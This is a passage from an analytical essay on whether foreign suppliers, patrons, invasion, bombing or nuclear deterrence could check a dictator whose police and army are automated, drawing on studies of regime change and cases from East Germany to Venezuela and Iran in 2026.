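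Chips are harder to withhold than aid, because the supplier earns a price *P* instead of spending *A*. The budget term becomes *S*(*R* + *P*), and refusing to sell makes sense only if the supplier minds helping the dictator more than it values his favours and money combined. Chips are also nearly as flexible as cash, since the same processor can analyse hospital scans or search police files. The supplier could keep more control by running the data centre itself and renting out only approved services, much as some donors pay for schools directly instead of giving the money to a corrupt treasury.

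### Leverage, linkage and rival patrons

*The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) distinguishes two sources of Western influence: a country's dependence on the West (leverage) and its ties to the West (linkage). It follows 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections in the early 1990s. Twenty-one of them became democracies at some point by 2019, but six of those slid back. Outside pressure was strongest where leverage and linkage were both high, as in East-Central Europe and the Americas.

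A chip supplier's influence would be a form of leverage, like diplomatic pressure or conditions on aid. Levitsky and Way's earlier article, *International Linkage and Democratization*, concluded that such pressure and conditions were rarely enough by themselves, and that linkage, meaning a country's ties abroad, contributed more consistently. But linkage works largely through local politicians, officials and business leaders, who oppose a power grab if they expect to lose their own foreign ties. In Guatemala, they broke with the president after he tried to seize dictatorial powers in 1993. When Honduras's president won re-election in a vote marred by irregularities, Washington kept quiet, and the country's elite felt little pressure to break with him. An automated ruler could ignore his elite whether or not they opposed him, so outsiders would have only leverage.

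Foreign pressure may also have worked partly because the regimes were weak. Levitsky and Way write that many autocrats tolerate competitive elections because they lack the means to crush their opponents. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down the president. Reliable police robots would have made that much harder.

A rival patron can weaken Western leverage by replacing whatever the West withholds. Cambodia's ruler, Hun Sen, allowed competitive elections in the 1990s under intense foreign pressure. Once that pressure had eased and China was supporting him, he banned the main opposition party. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega received subsidised oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid from Venezuela. He also cooperated with Washington on trade, drugs and border security, which weakened American support for punishing him. American assistance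 held steady through 2017 while he dismantled the country's democracy.

According to Levitsky and Way, China and Russia mostly back their geopolitical allies rather than dictatorships in general. This does little to protect a population whose ruler is useful to one of them. Rulers have fewer potential patrons for AI than for aid or oil, and few could refuse a demand that the United States and China agreed on. But as long as the two countries compete for customers, a ruler can threaten to switch, and each may worry more about losing him to the other than about how he treats his people.

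### When the patron leaves

The closest historical parallel to a regime that depends on a supplier instead of its people is one kept in power by a foreign patron's money, arms or troops. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) covers every autocracy that had such a patron between 1946 and 2010. Soviet sponsorship lowered the risk of collapse, but sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain made no clear difference. The paper's explanation is that the Soviet Union imposed effective protections against military coups on its clients, while the Western powers did not. If so, the most valuable thing a patron supplied was the obedience of the client's soldiers, and an automated ruler would hope to get that obedience from his machines instead.

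East Germany's government needed Soviet tanks to put down an uprising in June 1953. In 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet troops were still in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a cheaper foreign policy and better relations with the West, kept them in their barracks. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers let them pass. Nine days later the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker. On 9 November a muddled announcement about travel brought crowds to the Berlin Wall, where Harald Jäger, the officer on duty at one crossing, opened the barrier without orders. A machine in his place would have kept it closed until its orders changed. The country held free elections in March 1990.

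The Afghan republic held elections, so it was not a dictatorship, but its army could hardly operate without the United States. The American broadcaster VOA reported that a force of 300,000 collapsed during an 11-day Taliban offensive in August 2021. Two American presidents had wanted to end their country's longest war. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by SIGAR, the American government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, describes how their decision affected an army on which Washington had spent nearly $90 billion.

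Much of the damage to the Afghan army came from losing American air support and aircraft maintenance. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but limited them after its agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft on site. The army relied on those aircraft to move supplies, and units complained of shortages of ammunition, food and water. A robot army that relied on foreign technicians would have the same trouble, probably sooner.

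The rest of the damage came from how people reacted. Afghan soldiers had counted on the Americans to make their government pay them, and felt abandoned. The Taliban negotiated surrenders, and one district fell after another. In a 2022 interim report, SIGAR had called the withdrawal the most important single cause of the collapse and stressed its effect on morale. Robots would not have lost heart or accepted the Taliban's terms. The collapse did not benefit most Afghans, and the new rulers soon barred girls from secondary school.

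Bashar al-Assad survived more than a decade of civil war in Syria with the help of Russian aircraft, Iranian money and fighters from Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement. His torture of prisoners had not driven any of his patrons away, but by late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels began an offensive in the north on 27 November, and by 8 December they were in Damascus and Assad had fled to Moscow. He had raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, but this was far too late. His poorly paid conscripts took off their uniforms and went home.

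All three cases are collapses, so they can't show how often a regime survives the loss of its patron. North Korea and Cuba both outlived the Soviet Union. The collapses were quick because people on the government's side stopped defending it once they thought it would lose. Machines would go on defending an abandoned ruler until they were defeated or ran out of fuel or spare parts. Depending on his stocks, that could give him months or years to find another patron.

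### The terms on Gulf chips

Washington's recent chip deals with the Gulf monarchies show what a supplier with leverage asks for. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a partnership that would bring many more American chips to the Gulf. According to the White House, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as their own, and to align their security rules with American ones so that the chips would not end up elsewhere. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading GB300 processors, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, subject to security and reporting requirements.

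None of these announced conditions concerned the treatment of Emiratis or Saudis. In July 2024, ten months before the partnership, an Abu Dhabi court had sentenced 43 people to life in prison in a mass trial of government critics. American law would have allowed Washington to raise the matter, because under export rules in force since 2020, officials are supposed to consider human rights when they review nearly all licence applications. The governments have not published the full agreements, so they may have reached a private understanding, but there is no sign of one.

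G42, an ambitious company, gave up valuable Chinese suppliers because Washington was concerned about China. This is good evidence that leverage over chips works. If Washington had been as concerned about the 43 prisoners, it might have got some of them released.

The United States sometimes restricts technology because of repression. In October 2019 it blacklisted 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition company SenseTime, for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. However, China was already a rival, and the two countries were in a trade war. A government has much less to lose from punishing a rival's police than from offending a partner that is about to invest in its economy.

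A threat to cut off the Gulf would also become less credible as more data centres were built there. Microsoft alone plans to have spent $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and the end of 2029, and an embargo would strand much of that investment. Trump's waiver of the new Russia sanctions adds to the doubt. A Gulf ruler could reasonably expect Washington to defend its security interests and drop its other complaints.

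### A company cuts off a surveillance customer

Companies can also refuse to serve a customer without an order from their government. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 of the Israeli military was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

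Israel is not an autocracy, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in its elections, so they had no more say over this surveillance than a dictator's subjects would. In this case, a foreign supplier did act on behalf of the people being watched, and against a close ally of its own government.

But Microsoft acted slowly, making its announcement seven weeks after the first report. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its data out within days of that report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept other contracts with the Israeli military. Its privacy rules had made the surveillance harder to notice, because the company does not read what its customers store. It said its review relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

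Much of the pressure on Microsoft came from journalists and its own employees, some of whom lost their jobs for protesting. Similarly, two Polaroid workers discovered in 1970 that the company's cameras were producing photographs for the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry, and they started a boycott. Polaroid ended all sales to South Africa only in 1977, after learning that its distributor had secretly continued to supply the government. If AI did most of the work at a cloud company, its staff would have less power to embarrass or obstruct it. A supplier's restraint on a foreign government therefore depends partly on pressure from people in the supplier's own country.

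### The two checks side by side

| | Domestic check | Supplier's check |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers | A few foreign governments and companies |
| What they want | Pay, safety and freedom for themselves, though insiders may prefer privileges | Money, security and an edge over rivals, and occasionally better treatment of the population |
| How fast it acts | Hours for a mutiny, days for a general strike | Hours for a remote AI service, weeks or months for fuel, years for chips |
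| Can the ruler buy it off? | Insiders, often; a whole population only at great expense | Often, with one investment, base or security agreement |

A ruler who buys off his population has to give it something, such as higher wages, cheaper bread or better schools, so people gain even when the bribe keeps him in power. When he buys off a foreign supplier, the benefits go abroad. His subjects may even pay for them, since investing in another country's data centres leaves him less to spend at home.

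## Could foreign military intervention remove an automated autocracy?

Foreign invasion has ended some of the worst tyrannies on record. Of all the external limits on a ruler, it depends least on what he wants or needs. He can often buy off a foreign supplier, but probably not an army that has already crossed his border. However, invasion is rare, and many successful invaders had help from people inside the country. An automated autocracy would have replaced those people or could safely ignore them.

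### How often has foreign force removed a dictator?

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, looked at autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish the cause for 303 of them:

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
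| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers a longer period, also finds that coups are among the most common ways regimes end, along with changes that incumbents themselves guide. Mass revolt has become a bigger danger to dictators in recent years, according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*.

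Automation would block most of the first three routes in the table, which account for 267 of the 303 exits. Assassination and foreign invasion would remain possible, but would not necessarily become more frequent. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, which ruled for a combined 4,587 years. Sixteen foreign removals in about that many years is a risk of roughly 0.35% a year. If a regime faced no other danger, it would have an even chance of lasting about two centuries (ln 2 / 0.0035 ≈ 198 years).

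That is only a rough guide, because the two data sets don't cover exactly the same countries and years. The risk might be higher for an automated autocracy. Foreign governments have often been able to wait for a dictator's own generals to remove him, and they might act sooner if they knew that nobody else would remove him. The period also begins just after the Allies defeated Germany, Italy and Japan, so the data exclude those defeats.

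Foreign armies have also helped bring down rulers who would not be among Svolik's sixteen cases. In June 1982 Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost the Falkland Islands to Britain, and his fellow officers forced him out within days. The Greek junta collapsed in July 1974, days after its plot against the president of Cyprus provoked a Turkish invasion of the island. In both cases the regime's own officers ended its leaders' rule, so neither Britain nor Turkey had to march on the capital. An automated ruler who did not depend on such officers could lose a war abroad and stay in power.

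Svolik calls a ruler an established autocrat if his allies can no longer credibly threaten him. Among his examples, a foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. Machines could put down an uprising, but an invasion could still remove the ruler, or illness could kill him. According to *Military Rule* (2014), insurgents, crowds and invaders oust military strongmen more often than they oust civilian dictators or officers who rule as a group. This may be partly because strongmen start more conflicts. Geddes and colleagues note that personalist dictators start more wars, perhaps because 69% of them face exile, prison or death after losing power.

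### What made the invaders invade?

Idi Amin's government killed perhaps 300,000 Ugandans before any country invaded Uganda. In October 1978, his army occupied a strip of Tanzania. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove it back and took Kampala the following April. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians, but Vietnam invaded in December 1978 because the Khmer Rouge had repeatedly raided Vietnamese villages. Britain and France declared war on Germany for invading Poland, not for persecuting German Jews. The Soviet Union joined them only after Germany attacked it, and the United States only after Germany declared war on it.

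Each invasion saved many of the regime's subjects, although the invaders had mostly gone to war for other reasons. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia led China, the Khmer Rouge's patron, to attack Vietnam in February 1979, and the United Nations let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat for years.

Foreign governments have been more willing to encourage rebels than to fight for them. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush urged Iraqis to force Saddam Hussein aside. Many rose up, but American troops did not intervene when Saddam's army crushed them. *Prof. Klein*, a European Center for Populism Studies interview with a scholar of media and politics, traces this pattern back to the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

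Libya in 2011 is a partial exception, since NATO intervened there under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. But NATO fought mainly from the air, and Libyan rebels captured the cities. If robots had already defeated the rebels, NATO would have needed a large army of its own.

Automation might make foreign governments more willing to invade, because they too could send machines. The United States pulled out of Somalia after a battle in 1993 that killed 18 of its soldiers, and its voters would care much less about losing 18 robots. They might still care about the expense or about missile strikes on their own cities, and a ruler with nuclear weapons might never face an invasion.

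### What happens after foreigners remove a government

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes studied seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. On average, these countries became little more democratic than similar countries without such intervention. Democratic interveners were no better at producing democracy than autocratic ones, according to their summary for the Belfer Center, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. Removing the leader while leaving his institutions in place was least likely to produce democracy. The prospects were better if the intervener built new institutions, such as elections, in a country that was already rich, fairly homogeneous and used to representative government. Japan and West Germany, for example, had industrialised economies and low ethnic and linguistic diversity. Poor, weak states are easier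 to invade but less likely to become democratic afterwards.

Development helps democracy, perhaps partly because a modern economy needs educated workers, who can organise and bargain with the government. An automated autocracy might well be rich without needing those workers, so its wealth might do no more for democracy than oil wealth does.

Invasion can also leave people in greater danger than before. Downes wrote in a 2011 essay, *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, that more than 40% of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. Interveners often choose countries that are already unstable, so they may not have caused all of these wars. For *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes compiled cases from two centuries. According to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs, he concluded that regime change does make civil war and the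 violent removal of later leaders more likely, and that it doesn't make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely.

The Cato Institute's event page for the book *Catastrophic Success* gives two reasons why foreign-imposed regime change can go wrong. Intervention breaks up the target's army, and it makes the new government answer to a foreign power. Both happened in Iraq. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without work, and some of them joined the insurgency. Iraqi politicians then had to satisfy both Washington and their own voters, who often wanted different things.

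Automation could remove the first problem. Disbanded soldiers can go home armed and resentful, but robots would pose no such threat if the invader could switch them off. The second problem might take another form. A leader installed by foreigners could rely on the captured machines instead of the population's support, so he would need to please only the foreign power that installed him. This would reduce the risk of civil war, but the population would still live under an autocracy.

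### Venezuela without Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas, seized Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York to face drug charges. Cuba said 32 of its military and security personnel died in the raid. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

Most of the regime stayed in place. In October the Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed the generals among the country's key players. Rodríguez did change some of the people at the top, making more than 50 appointments in six months, including ministers and deputy ministers, according to Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026). The article describes a move from defiance under Maduro to government under supervision.

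Rodríguez's interim mandate was for 180 days. As it neared its end in early July, nobody knew what would come next, according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). By September there was still no election in sight, which *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026) attributes to Washington's view that Venezuela was not ready for one. In November Rodríguez, still acting president, told an interviewer she didn't know whether she would run (Mann, 2026, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*).

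Repression did ease. The government released some of its political prisoners, but 300 to 500 people were still detained for political reasons in September, according to Gestión's *ONU alerta de que el aparato represivo en Venezuela sigue “intacto”* (2026). The article reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission considered the state's repressive apparatus intact. The mission's experts warned that the government could reverse the progress unless institutions changed, according to the Citizen's *Post-Maduro Venezuela accused of keeping 'repressive apparatus'* (2026).

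This is roughly what Monten and Downes's research suggests will happen when only the leader is removed. The outcome could still change, since less than a year has passed. Kaire thinks Maduro's removal may have given regime insiders more independence. If so, the market reforms Washington is pressing for could make them feel threatened and lead to more repression. Downes told CNN, in remarks about the raid republished by the think tank Defense Priorities, that "what looks like an immediate success can turn into a long term failure". He had in mind Iran, where an American-backed coup in 1953 eventually led to the hostile Islamic Republic.

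According to the New York Times, a CIA source inside the Venezuelan government helped track Maduro for the raid. A ruler who replaced his ministers and bodyguards with machines would have fewer people who could betray him, but the machines would need data on his location, and foreigners might hack them.

### What bombs can and can't achieve

Bombing is cheaper than invasion, and governments have long hoped to use it instead. Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and found that bombing forces concessions when it wrecks the enemy's plan for winning the war, but rarely when it kills leaders or makes civilians suffer. Making civilians suffer through sanctions rarely works either.

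His account of Vietnam shows why the enemy's plan matters. American bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop a guerrilla war in the South, because the few supplies the guerrillas needed still got through. In 1972 the North attacked with tanks and artillery, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition, so bombing could stop the offensive. The North then became more willing to compromise. Horowitz and Reiter (2001) tested the argument statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* and found that bombing was more likely to succeed if the target's forces were vulnerable, but that its civilians' vulnerability made no difference.

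Some people dispute that punishment is so weak. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999, including its power stations, and President Slobodan Milošević gave up Kosovo although most of his army there had survived. Fear of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support may have influenced him as much as the bombing. But he stayed in office until October 2000, when he refused to accept defeat in an election and crowds stormed the parliament while the police mostly stood aside.

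Pape's findings suggest that bombing could do a lot against an automated autocracy's army but much less against its police. Attacking drones and robots would need roughly as much fuel, parts and ammunition as the North's tanks did. Police robots would need far less and could work close to their depots.

### Iran after eight months of war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. President Trump called the American part Operation Epic Fury (Jackson 2026, *An Unlearned Lesson*). The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about a week later clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. The bombing went well beyond military targets, hitting fuel depots, refineries, steel plants, research universities and a desalination plant (Sadeghi-Boroujerdi 2026, *Mosaic of Deterrence*).

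Washington also tightened sanctions, mostly against Iran's oil exports. In August the Treasury announced Operation Economic Outcast, which aimed to cut off the remaining oil revenue and make Iran negotiate an end to the war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The operation exposed five more sectors to sanctions, including aviation, shipping and gold.

Before the war, Pilkington doubted in *Today Venezuela, tomorrow Iran* that the Islamic Republic could survive if Trump decided to support the millions of Iranians who wanted a new system. He also pointed out that no state would fight for the Islamic Republic. It was still in power in the autumn, and analysts disagree about why it survived.

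One explanation for the Iranian regime's survival is that too many people had a stake in it. Neaman (2026) argues in *Regime Change* that Trump misunderstood the regime, which isn't a small group. RFE/RL's *Sanctions, War, Isolation* (2026) attributes the regime's survival to entrenched networks of power and a divided opposition. If this is right, many others were ready to run the system after Khamenei was killed.

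Iranians who opposed the government also had little chance to act. Trump had told them to keep protesting, but the Washington Institute's *Trump Told Iranians to Keep Protesting. Then He Abandoned Their Cause* says that the war left them worse off and American policy made them feel abandoned. According to Age of Revolutions (2026), the government shut down the internet almost completely on 8 January, which hid the scale of its crackdown for days, and did so again after the war began. The same article suggests that the regime's weak point is the rivalry between the regular army and the Revolutionary Guards, and considers a break between them more likely than a collapse within the Guards.

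Iran could also harm its attackers and their allies. It struck targets around the region and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage that carries much of the Gulf's oil and gas. This drove up energy prices worldwide, as Cole (2026) describes in *Iran achieved regime change in America*. Trump admitted that the war was partly to blame for his party's defeat in the November midterm elections. His aims had also shifted from changing the regime to destroying its nuclear programme, which made them harder to achieve. Sadeghi-Boroujerdi gives most weight to Iran's retaliation, arguing that Iran used the interdependence of the world economy to frustrate the attempt at regime change.

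These explanations can all be partly true, and one war can't show how much each mattered. But they have different implications for an automated autocracy. If the regime lasted because its networks held together, machines would do the same job more reliably, and outsiders would have no rivalry between army and Guards to exploit. If it lasted mainly because it could close Hormuz, automation would matter less than geography, and a landlocked dictator with no hold on world trade would be easier to wear down.

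Iran is better evidence about bombing than about invasion, because its attackers relied mainly on air power. *What We Could Learn from Regime Change Efforts in the Middle East* (Jackson and Anderson, 2026) discusses five earlier cases and argues that they show an over-reliance on force to achieve political ends. Even so, Iran's government survived the death of its leader, heavy bombing and years of sanctions, which suggests that outsiders would find an automated government very hard to remove without occupying the country.

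### An enemy that can't desert

Armies often lose because their soldiers stop fighting, long before most are dead. In the 1991 Gulf War, more than 80,000 Iraqi soldiers were captured, and many of them had been looking for someone to surrender to. In 2003, American aircraft dropped leaflets telling Iraqi troops to go home. Many did, and Baghdad fell three weeks into the invasion.

Leaflets urging surrender would have no effect on a robot army, so an invader might have to destroy or disable most of the machines. The invader would also get less help from the population. In Afghanistan in 2001, the United States initially needed only a few hundred soldiers on the ground because the Afghan fighters of the Northern Alliance did most of the ground fighting. Rebels who had already lost to an automated police force could not provide that kind of help.

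Software flaws could weaken a robot army much as desertion weakens a human one. Soldiers desert one by one or unit by unit, but thousands of robots may run the same software, so a single flaw could disable all of them. An attacker who wanted the army to change sides would have to hack the robots instead of persuading soldiers. The defender could also repair the flaw in every robot at once, so the attacker would probably save it for the first hours of an invasion.

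### Striking the data centres

The war of 2026 showed that data centres are easy to hit. In early March, Iranian drones directly struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the company. The attacks caused structural damage and cut off power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further harm. Amazon divides the region into three groups of data centres so that services can survive the loss of one, but the strikes impaired two.

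Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other parts of the world, but a regime under attack could do that only if a friendly state agreed to host it. A week before the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed government data to leave the country, and officials then copied tax and property records to cloud servers in friendly states. An autocrat with a willing patron could likewise run part of his automated police state from the patron's territory, and an attacker would have to risk war with the patron to stop it.

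An autocrat could spread his chips over more sites at home. Suppose a regime has 200,000 chips, needs 50,000 to control its population, and faces an enemy that can destroy ten sites on the first night. The regime would lose all its chips if they were in four large data centres, but would keep 100,000, twice its minimum, if they were spread over twenty sites with 10,000 each. But the enemy could attack again the next night, so spreading the chips out may save the regime only if it can hide the remaining sites or shoot down the attackers.

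Hiding the data centres would be difficult. By Woodward and Rogoyski's power figures, a site with 10,000 chips would need about 13 to 18 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. The ruler could put the site under a mountain, as Iran did with its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. The United States had to use its heaviest conventional bunker-busting bombs there in June 2025, and experts disagreed afterwards about how much damage they did. An underground data centre would still need power lines, network cables and a way to get rid of the heat, all of which reach the surface somewhere.

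Software is much easier to protect than hardware. The ruler could keep copies of his AI models and police records in a hundred places for very little money. He could also build smaller chips into the robots so that they could patrol and shoot without a data centre. These robots would be less well coordinated, but perhaps good enough against unarmed people.

Attacks on electricity have a poor record of removing human-run regimes. In 1991 American-led bombing knocked out most of Iraq's power supply, but Saddam Hussein kept enough loyal troops to crush the uprisings that followed. An automated regime would be more vulnerable than Saddam's, because it would lose its data centres as soon as their generators ran out of fuel. The attacks would also harm its subjects, because the same power stations supply hospitals and water pumps.

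Hackers can do similar damage without bombs. In December 2015 they cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within hours. A state that had dismissed its engineers would need robots that could do the same, controlled over a network the hackers had not reached. Disconnecting machines from the internet helps but does not fully protect them. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, got into Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges.

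The Ukrainian engineers' quick repairs also show why a cyberattack alone would probably not bring down a regime. It creates a few hours or days of confusion, and someone has to act in that time. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before the invasion of February 2022, but the invading army failed to take Kyiv. In an automated autocracy, people who knew when the machines would stop might try to overthrow the regime themselves, though they would risk being massacred if the machines started again.

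### Killing or capturing the ruler

If every machine obeys one man, he looks like the obvious target. Yet human-run dictatorships outlast the fall of the dictator about half the time, according to Geddes and colleagues. A dictator's death can still lead to reform. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful assassinations with failed attempts, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

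But that reform depends on people, such as a successor who wants to end a war or officers who have grown tired of the old policies. In an automated autocracy, what happened after the ruler's death would depend on the instructions he had left. He could have his machines obey a chosen successor, but the successor would then have a reason to kill him. If he had them shut down instead, he would have no heir to fear, but his death would leave the country without police or working power stations, so foreigners might hesitate to kill him.

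An autocrat could also order his robot army to keep following its last orders after his death, and then nobody could call it off. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant with orders not to surrender, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, when his former commander flew out and relieved him of duty. Most Japanese forces had laid down their arms in 1945 when Emperor Hirohito told them to, which is partly why the Americans kept him on the throne. An enemy that killed the only person a robot army obeyed could face the same problem the Philippine police had with Onoda, on a much larger scale.

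Capturing the ruler would therefore be more useful than killing him, if his captors could make him order his machines to stop fighting. He might protect himself by having the machines ignore any order he gave from captivity. A negotiated exit could avoid this problem, and a ruler who relied on machines would have no generals or party to veto one. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want a personalist dictator to leave probably need to offer him safe exile. Such offers are harder to believe after the case of Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, who accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave him up for trial three years later, and he is serving a 50-year sentence.

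If the raid succeeds and the ruler hands over his passwords, the foreign government controls a complete police state that obeys it as readily as it obeyed him. In Venezuela, Washington had to work through Rodríguez and the generals, who had interests of their own. In an automated autocracy, the foreign government would need no local partners. It could dismantle the system and hold elections, or it could keep the system running until the country signed oil contracts on terms that favored the foreign government. The population would have no more power to refuse than before.

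## Does military deterrence restrain the ruler or protect him?

Invasions are rare partly because states spend so much on preventing them. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. It may be the cheapest way for other states to keep an automated autocracy from attacking them, but the ruler can use it too. With nuclear weapons, he could keep out anyone who wanted to free his subjects.

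### Threats and promises

A deterrent threat fails if its target doubts that anyone would carry it out. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a classic account of deterrence, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the small American garrison in West Berlin. The garrison could not have stopped the Soviet army, but it made the American threat credible because a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers, and after that no president could easily have stayed out of the war.

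Robots would be a poor deterrent if a large state used them to guard a small ally, because an automated autocrat could destroy them and hope that the large state would accept the loss.

The target also has to believe that he will be safe if he holds back. Schelling pointed out that a man with a gun can stop you by threatening to shoot if you take another step, but only if you think he won't shoot when you stand still. For a dictator, safety includes staying in power. A government that wants to deter him from invading a neighbour therefore has to convince him that it won't overthrow him if he stays at home, however he treats the people there. If it also threatens to remove him for running prison camps, he has less reason to keep the peace, because he may expect to be deposed whether or not he invades.

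Deterrence can therefore succeed without helping the ruler's subjects, as it has in Korea. The American alliance with South Korea protects South Koreans, but it was not designed to free the 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners that a United Nations commission of inquiry estimated North Korea was holding in 2014.

Governments have occasionally used threats of force to protect people from their own ruler. From 1991 to 2003, American and British aircraft patrolled northern Iraq, and the Kurds there largely governed themselves. In 2013, after a gas attack near Damascus, the threat of American strikes led Bashar al-Assad to give up most of his chemical weapons, but he went on killing his opponents by other means. Threats like these must be tied to an act that everyone can see, such as a gas attack or a column of tanks entering a city. An automated police state might never commit such an act,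 because it could find protest organisers early and arrest them one at a time.

### The ruler's own deterrent

Nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger state can demand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said that in a dispute between nuclear powers, the size of each side's economy and army matters less than how much each side cares and how much risk it will run. A dictator cares about few things more than his own survival. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have little ability to force it to do anything it strongly opposes.

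North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, and no one has invaded it since. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had no nuclear weapons. United Nations inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States invaded in 2003. That December, Gaddafi agreed to give up his own programme. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces, and rebels killed him. That March, a few days after the bombing started, North Korea's foreign ministry described the Libyan deal as a way to disarm a country before attacking it.

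North Korea and Libya are weaker evidence than they seem that nuclear weapons protect a dictator from invasion. North Korea had gone 53 years without an invasion when it tested its first nuclear device. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the North's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. China has also been the North's treaty ally since 1961. Libya was far from having a bomb when it gave up its programme, and much of its equipment was still in crates. If Gaddafi had kept the programme, he might have provoked an earlier attack instead of preventing one. Most dictators without nuclear weapons are never invaded.

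Trying to build a nuclear bomb can provoke an attack. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the American government justified the 2003 invasion largely by citing weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, and Iran had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. The most dangerous time for a ruler may be between starting a nuclear programme and finishing it.

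A ruler with a working nuclear arsenal is probably much safer from a foreign army than one without. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but refused to shoot down Russian aircraft or send troops to fight, and President Biden said a direct clash would mean a third world war. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, but this did not threaten to bring down the Russian government.

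Nuclear weapons do not protect a ruler from his own people. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. Hard-liners had tried to save it with a coup that August, but the coup failed when special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Obedient machines would have stormed it, so an autocrat with both nuclear weapons and an automated police force would be protected against the two main ways dictators have been forced out, from abroad and from within.

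### Is a ruler with robot soldiers easier to deter?

Some kinds of dictatorship start more conflicts than others. Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that the difference depends on who can hold the leader to account. In civilian regimes with a powerful elite, insiders can punish a leader for a reckless war, and these regimes are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas also have insiders who can restrain the leader, but they are officers, who are readier to use force. Nobody can predictably restrain or remove a personalist ruler who is too aggressive, and the people who reach the top of such regimes tend to be more willing to use force in the first place.

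An automated autocrat would be a personalist ruler with no insiders, so by Weeks's argument he ought to be more dangerous than other personalist rulers. He would also have no soldiers' families to worry about. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and the losses made the war unpopular at home before Mikhail Gorbachev ended it.

Automation would remove some of the reasons dictators have for fighting. Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly to win back public support, which the ruler of an automated autocracy would not need. He could also give up a hopeless war, since he would have no officers to overthrow him for losing it.

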